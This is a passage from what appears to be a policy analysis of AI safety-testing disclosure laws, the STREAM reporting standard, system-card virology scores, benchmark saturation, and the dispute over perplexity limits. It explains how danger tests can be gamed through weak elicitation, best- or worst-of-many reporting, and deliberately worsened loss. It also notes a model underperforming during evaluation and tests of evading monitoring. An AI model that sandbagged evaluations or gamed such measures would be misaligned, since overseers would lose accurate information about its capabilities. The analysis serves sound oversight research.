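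A mandate to report summaries of test results is easier to defend in court than a mandate to produce a safety case, because a model's score on a virology task is a fact, while many people would dispute a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case would, however, give readers more information. SB 53 is also easier for California to defend because it lets developers set their own thresholds and choose their own wording.

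### Helping attackers and competitors

Published test results could show attackers how to misuse a model, or show competitors how it works. All three state laws allow redactions, so a developer need not publish the questions from a weapons test or a method that got past its safeguards. An attacker could still learn which model to try from a bare statement that it has crossed a threshold for biological weapons. But attackers can also find that out by using the model, and Anthropic made such statements before any law required them.

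The confidential reports on internal use are a greater concern, because anyone who broke into one of the state agencies that receive them could learn about unreleased models. A single federal recipient would be safer, but the main federal proposal would also send copies of such reports to any state attorney general who signed up, so they could end up in more offices than they do now.

### False reassurance

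Governor Newsom had a different worry when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million to train. In his veto message, as quoted by CSIS, Newsom warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he thought a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also concentrates on the largest models, so his objection applies to it too, though less strongly. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so people have less reason to mistake it for a guarantee of safety.

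It is also hard to tell which models the laws cover. Using outside estimates, CSIS counted three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. Alston & Bird had listed products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta as subject to New York's law. CSIS's count is probably too low, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. Someone who finds no report for a model can't easily tell whether its developer broke the law or was never covered.

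A detailed report can also make a badly tested model look safe. Outside checking is a better remedy for this than repealing the laws, because after a repeal companies would still call their products safe and critics would have less evidence to examine.

### What the White House has done

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a federal agency can override one where Congress has given it the power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center contends that no president or agency can erase a state law, which is slightly too strong.

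The December order relies on indirect pressure. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the attorney general announced one in a January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, so the administration has not ruled out a federal duty to report.

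Alston & Bird expected the task force to challenge the California and New York laws. Neither the Justice Department nor any developer appears to have sued over them, or over the Illinois law. The government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law after the order seems to have been in Colorado, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). In April 2026, xAI sued over that state's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The department argues that the ban violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it makes companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. A win on those grounds would pose little threat to a law about reporting test results.

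A more relevant case is xAI's suit against a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) lists the law as upheld. That is encouraging for SB 53, but the listing is only a title and may refer to a preliminary ruling.

The March recommendations go further than the order. Under them, Congress would stop states from regulating AI development and would not create a new federal body to write AI rules. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls the four-page document "thin on details". The recommendations include no duty to publish safety test results, so Congress could follow them by ending state reporting mandates without replacing them.

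The June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers voluntary testing instead. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials use a classified process to measure the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Officials might learn far more this way than they could from a published summary, but the public would learn almost nothing. The scheme also does not test whether models can help with biological weapons.

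The administration makes exceptions to its dislike of mandates. CSIS reports that ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Developers might reasonably prefer a clear law to sudden orders like that. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* similarly argues that without a clear law, neither governments nor developers can be sure how to manage advanced systems.

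### The Great American AI Act

The main proposal for a single federal law is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on June 4, but nobody had introduced it in Congress by December.

The draft would require developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering the same four subjects as reports under California's SB 53. The California reports must include "summaries" of the assessments and results, while the draft's must include "information relating to" each one. The draft's wording might make it harder to leave out an embarrassing test, but it doesn't clearly require more detail. The Commerce Department could require more, because the draft lets it set minimum standards for the reports and rules on how developers assess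 risk. The draft's redaction rules are nearly the same as California's.

The ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows to be inaccurate. A misleading claim about catastrophic risk in a press release could break California's law but not this one.

The draft is stronger on audits. Every six months, an organisation licensed by CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would examine each large developer. The auditor would have access to unredacted records and would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company kept its promises. But the audit reports would go to CAISI and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get only periodic summaries of findings across companies, instead of the redacted reports that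 Illinois will require.

#### Three years without state laws

In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. According to an FAQ from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into national standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. States could still regulate what happens at or after a model's release, so a state might argue that it can still require its transparency report, which is due at release. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects the three frontier laws to be affected most, but warns that many state AI laws do not neatly separate development from release.

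The ban on state laws would apply as soon as the Act passed, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. The ban and the federal reporting and audit duties would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers might therefore have to meet the framework and audit requirements for only two of the three years. Trahan's office says the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged. If Congress failed to act, states could presumably enforce their own laws again.

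The draft is unlikely to become law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission on AI criticised the draft as inadequate. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers doubted that it would get out of committee. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may have changed its prospects. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. That Congress first meets on January 3, 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

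## Whether outsiders can judge a model from its published results

Neither the state laws nor the federal draft lists the facts a developer must publish about a test, and a score can mislead without them. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. A reader could have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. SecureBio later ran both models on a harder version of the test, in which a model must pick every correct answer instead of one, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

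*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to show how much a test's format matters. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the easier format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder one. But few readers would have guessed that the format could hide the difference between the two models.

### What a reader needs to know

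To check a result, an outsider needs to know at least:

- which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards
- how many questions the test had, and how many times the model took it
- how the testers carried out elicitation
- how well people do on the same test
- what score would have changed the developer's decision
- who wrote, ran and graded the test

The most detailed standard for reporting such facts is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the test works, elicitation, the model's scores, the human baseline and how the developer interpreted the results. Developers earn half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and one point for meeting the fuller version. For example, a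 developer earns half a point on uncertainty by giving a confidence interval, and the full point by also stating how many times it ran the test.

One criterion concerns what a score could prove. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory skills, so the developer treats a lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill and a higher score mainly as a reason to test further. The developer should also disclose whether it chose the 60% threshold before or after seeing the model's score.

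Another criterion is whether the developer states what results would have led it to the opposite verdict. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body.

Developers can leave out details that would help an attacker if an independent body has seen those details and vouches for them in the report. Developers get no credit for information that appears only in another document, because readers should find the evidence in one place.

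STREAM's first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, so it does not apply to expert red-teaming or trials with people. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a useless test well.

### What three developers left out in 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so the grades probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They invited the companies to object before finalizing the grades.

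Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria in STREAM because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No report met the other seven, even partly. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have overturned its conclusion.

Individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of longer questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

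Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models and showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to the chart, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and came close to them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Readers of the original chart would have seen modest progress, but not that the model was about as good as an expert.

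McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with each other can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks little riskier than the last while overall ability becomes alarming. Anthropic judges each new model partly against the last, which leaves it open to this criticism.

### One virology score from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). OpenAI used an early version of the same test for o3. The table applies STREAM's first five groups of criteria to Anthropic's result, leaving out the criteria that don't apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline.

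| What STREAM asks for | What Anthropic published about the VCT result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat | Knowledge of virology, relevant to people with basic technical training making known weapons | Partly |
| Scores that would show or rule out danger | A score is "notable" if it reaches the expert average of 0.221; no score rules danger out | Partly |
| Sample question | None | No |
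| Number of questions | Not stated | No |
| Format and scoring | Multiple choice, but not whether a question can have several correct answers | Partly |
| Origin of the answer key | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created the test; nothing on how they checked the answers | Partly |
| Model version | Unclear | No |
| Safeguards during the test | A general account of refusals, with no figure for this test | Partly |
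| Elicitation | The test now supports thinking and effort settings; nothing on prompts, tools or limits | No |
| Summary score | The mean of all runs, with no reason for choosing the mean | Partly |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals on a chart, but not the number of runs | Partly |
| Results under other conditions | None for this model | No |
| Who the experts were | Not stated | No |
| The experts' score | An average of 0.221, with no margin of error | Partly |
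| The experts' time and resources | Not stated | No |

On this reading, the result partly meets eight of the 15 criteria and fully meets none. Applying STREAM takes some judgement, so another grader might score a few criteria higher. Anthropic also described the test in earlier cards, so a reader who consults them could fill some of the gaps.

The card's failure to say which model version scored 0.58 is harder to excuse. Early in the section on catastrophic risk, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that refusals tended to lower scores on the tests for known weapons, so several of the scores came from an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic adds that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, though it doubts that this affected its conclusions.

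The missing detail about format could also mislead people. OpenAI published a score of 59% for o3, so a reader who compared the two companies' scores might conclude that Anthropic's 2026 model was no better at virology than OpenAI's 2025 model. It is probably fairer to compare Anthropic's score with the 44% that o3 scored on the harder version, because Reed and colleagues list that version as the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. The experts also took the harder version, so their average should be a fair comparison too.

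Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old software, but the order reversed under the new software, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. By the same logic, Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 doesn't show whether it knows more or less virology than Mythos 5.

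Readers can still conclude that the model almost certainly beats the average expert on these questions, because the gap between 0.58 and the expert average is about nine times the largest shift the software update caused. That supports Anthropic's decision to treat the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons.

The score supports few other conclusions. It doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work, and it has little bearing on CB-2, because Anthropic uses the VCT only to assess known weapons. It also doesn't measure the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the version the public uses. A higher score would not have changed anything, because Anthropic's only threshold for the VCT is 0.221, and OpenAI's o3 had already scored twice that in 2025.

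Anthropic reports another test in the same card much more fully. The model studies data on RNA sequences, predicts how well other sequences will work, and designs new ones. The biotech company Dyno Therapeutics had given the task to 57 skilled people since 2018 and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens of text, and ran it eight times. It set one threshold at the 75th percentile of the human participants and another at the best participant's score.

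Anthropic also handled a change of scoring on the RNA test well. It published new measures that distinguish recent models better but continued to apply its two lines to the old measures, so readers can see that it didn't change the scoring to get a more convenient answer. Describing the VCT equally well would take little space, because McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria when they wrote sample answers.

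### The evidence that decided the verdict

Neither the VCT nor the RNA test settled whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient. It relied largely on experts who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and sometimes misrepresented published research.

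The card does better on some of STREAM's criteria for interpretation. Anthropic explains how the evidence supports its verdict and reports that two of the chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. It also admits that most of the experts used an earlier version whose weaknesses were probably somewhat worse than the final model's, and that this modestly reduced its confidence. But it doesn't state what findings would have led it to conclude that the model had crossed CB-2.

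This omission matters particularly for an exercise in which Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, paired five biologists with specialists in using AI models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the experts' teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with its partner that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though the experts kept a modest edge.

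CB-2 depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, so this result seems to be evidence that the model crosses it. Anthropic could reasonably reply that experts in plant disease are much easier to find than the world-leading specialists CB-2 refers to, and that five teams are too few to prove much. But because Anthropic published no standard for judging the exercise, readers can't tell whether any result from it would have changed the verdict.

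STREAM would not cover this exercise, though it offers preliminary advice on reporting trials with people, for others to develop. A full standard for trials and expert exercises would be especially useful now that Anthropic relies on them for its hardest decisions.

### Grading whole companies

Other reviews grade companies on what they promise or disclose overall. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and reasons for each score.

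Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so Stelling and colleagues argue that much better frameworks are already feasible. Companies could improve most easily in governance, where combining the best existing practices would score 75% but the median company scored 20%. The gap was smallest in analysing and evaluating risk, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

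Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. The reports that California requires have the same weakness, because readers learn very little from being told that a model stayed below a vague threshold. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for holding them accountable.

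The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, and his colleagues, and other experts might weight them differently. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they checked whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. A company could therefore raise its score by promising more without changing what it does.

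For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives each company a letter grade for its safety practices. The July 2025 edition found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Outsiders therefore had almost no test results of this kind by which to judge the other four.

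Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cited in the California Report, came out in a new edition in December 2025. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. That drop probably overstates the decline in transparency, because the new edition used different indicators and added companies. IBM ranked first with 95, and the leading frontier developers ranked in the middle.

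The three reviews found large gaps in what companies promise or disclose, but they measure different things. Stanford's index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a high score doesn't mean outsiders can check a company's tests for biological weapons. A company can have one of the best safety frameworks and still publish a virology score without saying how many questions the test had, as Anthropic did.

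### Long reports and useful ones

Some readers treat a long system card as a sign of openness. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he also preferred Anthropic's 150-page card to Google's brief one, though he noted Anthropic had withheld some test results.

A long card gives a reader like him more evidence to question and more chances to notice a contradiction, like the one over which version of Mythos 5.1 Anthropic tested. But length is a poor guide to how well a company reports any one test. OpenAI's o3 report was much shorter than Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, yet on its best-reported test it at least partly met a slightly larger share of the applicable STREAM criteria.

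To compare companies, readers need the same facts about the same tests from each. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) turned the reports on new models into Pokémon-style cards to make the differences easier to understand, but simpler presentation can't make results from different tests comparable. They point out that companies often test different things, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

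### Standard formats

Researchers have proposed several formats that would make reports easier to check. Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' computing resources and access to data, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. EvalCards, from later that year, are disclosure forms for AI benchmarks in general. STREAM goes into more detail on dangerous capabilities and includes a three-page template.

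Audit cards and STREAM would work well together. An audit card would show that METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which helps a reader judge how much the evaluators could have found. STREAM would show how a developer got a score and what it means.

It is unclear whether any developer has committed to using one of these formats. Anthropic's biology results for Mythos 5.1 do not follow STREAM's template. The VCT result still lacks a sample question, a full account of elicitation and a statement of what would have overturned the verdict, the same gaps that Reed and colleagues found in all three reports from 2025. However, Anthropic now gives confidence intervals for the VCT, which were missing from its report on Claude Opus 4.

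SB 53 took effect between those two Anthropic reports, but a single result can't show whether the law made a difference. Reed and colleagues already had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed. A better test would be to apply the same grading method to many companies' cards from before and after January 2026. Reed and colleagues' grades would provide some of the data from before that date.

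Other fields have established lasting reporting standards. McCaslin and colleagues cite the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced in 2019. Such standards are now widespread at machine learning conferences, which require authors to describe their data, code and methods. A conference can enforce its checklist by rejecting papers, but no American official has to accept a system card before a company releases a model.

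New York's new AI office, which may add reporting requirements, could come closest to playing that role in the United States. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice already have to send the EU AI Office much of the information needed to meet the STREAM standard. A company that has prepared this material for officials could publish most of it with little extra work and have an outside body vouch for the parts too dangerous to release.

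## Whether reporting rules produce better benchmarks

A company can accurately describe a poor test. Supporters of mandatory reporting expect it to improve the tests as well, because outsiders will criticise weak ones and companies will want to avoid embarrassment. But having to publish a result also gives a company more reason to care how the result looks, which could make the tests worse.

### Opposite incentives

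Developers want high scores on tests of useful skills such as coding, because those scores win customers. They want low scores on tests of danger, because a high score for help with biological weapons, for example, can lead to stronger safeguards, a later release and bad publicity.

Coding benchmarks and danger tests measure many of the same abilities, since a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs is usually good at exploiting them too. But a company has more reason to try hard on the coding benchmark, where it benefits from testing every prompt, tool and setting until the score stops rising. On a danger test, the company benefits from a low score, so a team that stops early gets a more convenient answer. The testers may sincerely want to find any danger, but the company sets their deadline and computing budget.

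Readers can look for this by comparing how a developer ran the two kinds of test. If the developer allowed the model a million tokens for each coding task and 100,000 for each hacking task, the hacking score probably understates what the model can do.

#### A danger test with the line at 50

Suppose a test for dangerous capabilities has 100 questions, and a model that gets 50 or more right needs stronger safeguards. With good prompts and tools, a model answers 55% correctly over many runs, so it needs those safeguards. But its score varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about five points. If its answers are independent, it will score below 50 in about 13% of runs by chance. A developer that ran the test five times and published only the lowest score would have about an even chance of reporting a result below 50.

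Weak elicitation is much more likely than luck to produce a result below the threshold. If testers leave out a useful tool or cut the time allowed, and the model's true success rate falls to 45%, about 82% of runs will end below the threshold. This can happen without anyone hiding a bad run or misreporting a number. Testers can even weaken elicitation by accident, as in the flawed tests that Anthropic admitted to in 2024.

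#### The best of 27 versions

Companies had the opposite incentive on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

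Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. Every score includes some luck, and the highest score probably includes more good luck than the others. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score among 27 equally good versions will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice on the real site under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their average.

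Real versions of a model differ from each other, so a company that tests many of them also finds the one that best suits the test. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. In the paper's simulations, testing more versions also raised the top score, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, but their experiment with identical copies is simple enough for others to repeat.

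The same method can produce a lower score on a test of dangerous capabilities. In the 100-question example, the lowest of 27 runs by the 55% model would be about 45.

Readers can rarely catch selective reporting because they have nothing to compare a score with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) catalogued about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings may explain many of those gaps, but 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

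### How the danger tests wore out

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that people can no longer use the scores to tell models apart or rule out danger. A test of dangerous capabilities can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before models answer every question correctly. For example, leading models passed the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 but were still well short of a perfect score in September 2026.

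Multiple-choice tests were the first biology tests to become too easy for AI models. Google DeepMind used six sets of questions to test Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, according to a Future of Life Institute comparison of eight developers. One was a virology set from SecureBio, three came from the research group FutureHouse, and two from a public benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Reed and colleagues showed that the model already beat or nearly matched human experts on all six.

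By then, some developers had added longer tasks, including a virology set that Anthropic developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was scoring so high on two long virology tasks that they, too, had little room left to measure improvement.

The newer biology tests, such as OpenAI's set of unpublished experiments, Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task and Anthropic's 16-hour planning exercises, take longer and rely on either more people or unpublished data.

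In cybersecurity, developers relied heavily on hacking-competition puzzles, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed program. When NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, compared 2025 models, the best score was 73.5% on Cybench, a public set of such puzzles, and 66.7% on CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in real software.

By July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) were using a harder test called ExploitBench, in which a model is given a flaw and must build a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2% in that assessment (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026), which already left them about as little room to improve as Cybench had a year earlier. AISI has since introduced three new "cyber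 ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to attack, with stronger defences.

METR's test of how long a task a model can complete had a similar problem. According to an Anthropic essay reposted by 53AI, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks.

Outside specialists built or helped build many of these tests. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic's partners on cyberattack tests include the security firm Irregular, which worked on 23 private hacking challenges, and Carnegie Mellon University, which worked on simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. The comparison doesn't state who paid, but developers presumably paid for the tests they commissioned, and British taxpayers fund AISI. A developer that pays for a test can influence what it covers and may see the questions.

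A harder test for dangerous capabilities also suits the developer, because scores fall again, which makes its model look safer. The harder test is an improvement only if a low score is good evidence of safety. A model that fails to plan a novel weapon, for example, might still be able to help someone make a known one.

### What drove the change

Regulation probably had little to do with the first round of replacements. Developers were already using many of the longer biology tasks and simulated networks in 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect and before EU officials could enforce their rules. Companies may have prepared for those laws early, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to replace a test that has stopped working.

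SB 53 may also apply to fewer models than many people assumed. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). If Kaplan's way of counting operations matches the law's, most of those models fell below its threshold, and Anthropic published their system cards for other reasons. The EU's lower threshold may still have covered some of them. The disclosure makes CSIS's count of only three models above the SB 53 threshold in May 2026 more plausible.

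Tests of usefulness also become too easy as models improve, and researchers replace them without any legal duty to do so. Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on coding tasks, had reached version 4.0 by October 2026. Some of the improvement in safety tests would therefore have happened without reporting rules.

Safety frameworks gave some companies another reason to develop better tests. Anthropic tightens its safeguards when test results are unclear, which annoys customers, so it benefits from more conclusive tests. This incentive is useful, but it is stronger for tests that might show a model is safe than for tests that might show it is dangerous.

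Voluntary disclosure probably helped as well, mostly by letting outsiders find faults, such as the virology test format that hid o3's progress. But it is hard to separate the effect of disclosure from that of a company's general interest in safety. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported no tests for biological or cyber risks. Meta reported testing for help with weapons but gave no details. These companies may have tested less because nobody required them to publish, or published little because they had tested little.

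Ordinary research and the companies' own frameworks therefore explain most of the change in benchmarks up to 2026 better than reporting laws do. The laws could matter more from now on, especially in Europe, where the Code of Practice sets standards for how developers run their tests.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure that doesn't depend on exam questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested common limits, based partly on perplexity, that companies would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

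Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word (strictly, the token) that actually came next, the average of −ln *p* over a long text is the model's "loss", and perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

Saturation is less of a problem for perplexity than for a quiz, because a model can keep improving its predictions by small amounts, although nobody knows exactly how low perplexity can go. To support the proposal, OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on a private sample of its own code. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Publishing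 the figures gave OpenAI's competitors valuable information and let outsiders learn that progress in pretraining had sped up sharply.

Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect what the model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88, but scored only 137. A limit on how low a model's loss could go would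 have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that loss would be easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the finished model, and this would cost almost nothing, as 凤凰网 reports. Perplexity is a useful research tool today because a company trying to build a better model wants the number to be low, but under a limit the company would want it to look high, which is the same incentive problem that danger tests have.

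Larsen, Lifland and Westover had already described an extreme version of the trick in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A very capable model could avoid the letter Z entirely by giving any word containing it a probability of zero. Because −ln 0 is infinite, the model's perplexity would be infinite too. Anyone would notice that, but a company could probably find subtler methods.

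Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit. They think competent auditors could catch most serious cheating by reading the training code and data, and by giving the model extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Auditors might find it harder to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick or a legitimate choice. Even so, Larsen and colleagues consider the limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

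Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that capability among open-weight models with the same perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. This suggests that a limit might slow progress by about half, but Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models.

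Kaplan would combine loss with a measure of the finished model's overall capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies could game some of these too. If a capability index became a limit, a developer would have a reason to test its model half-heartedly. Kaplan also wants independent auditors working inside the companies to check the figures, and this matters more than the choice of index.

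Voluntary publication worked well here. Within two weeks of OpenAI's post, people at a competitor, a nonprofit evaluator and an independent research group had analysed the measure, and debate about its weaknesses began before any rule depended on it. A mandate might not have produced the same result, because SB 53's four summaries do not have to include loss figures.

### Moonshot's hacking score

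The Chinese developer Moonshot clearly showed both incentives when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It advertised a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. It also announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and nobody can recall a model after that. It therefore removed material related to cyberattacks from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.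 The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

Moonshot lowered this danger score by changing the model rather than by testing it less thoroughly, which is the response supporters of reporting hope for. The effect was modest. The share of tasks the model solved fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

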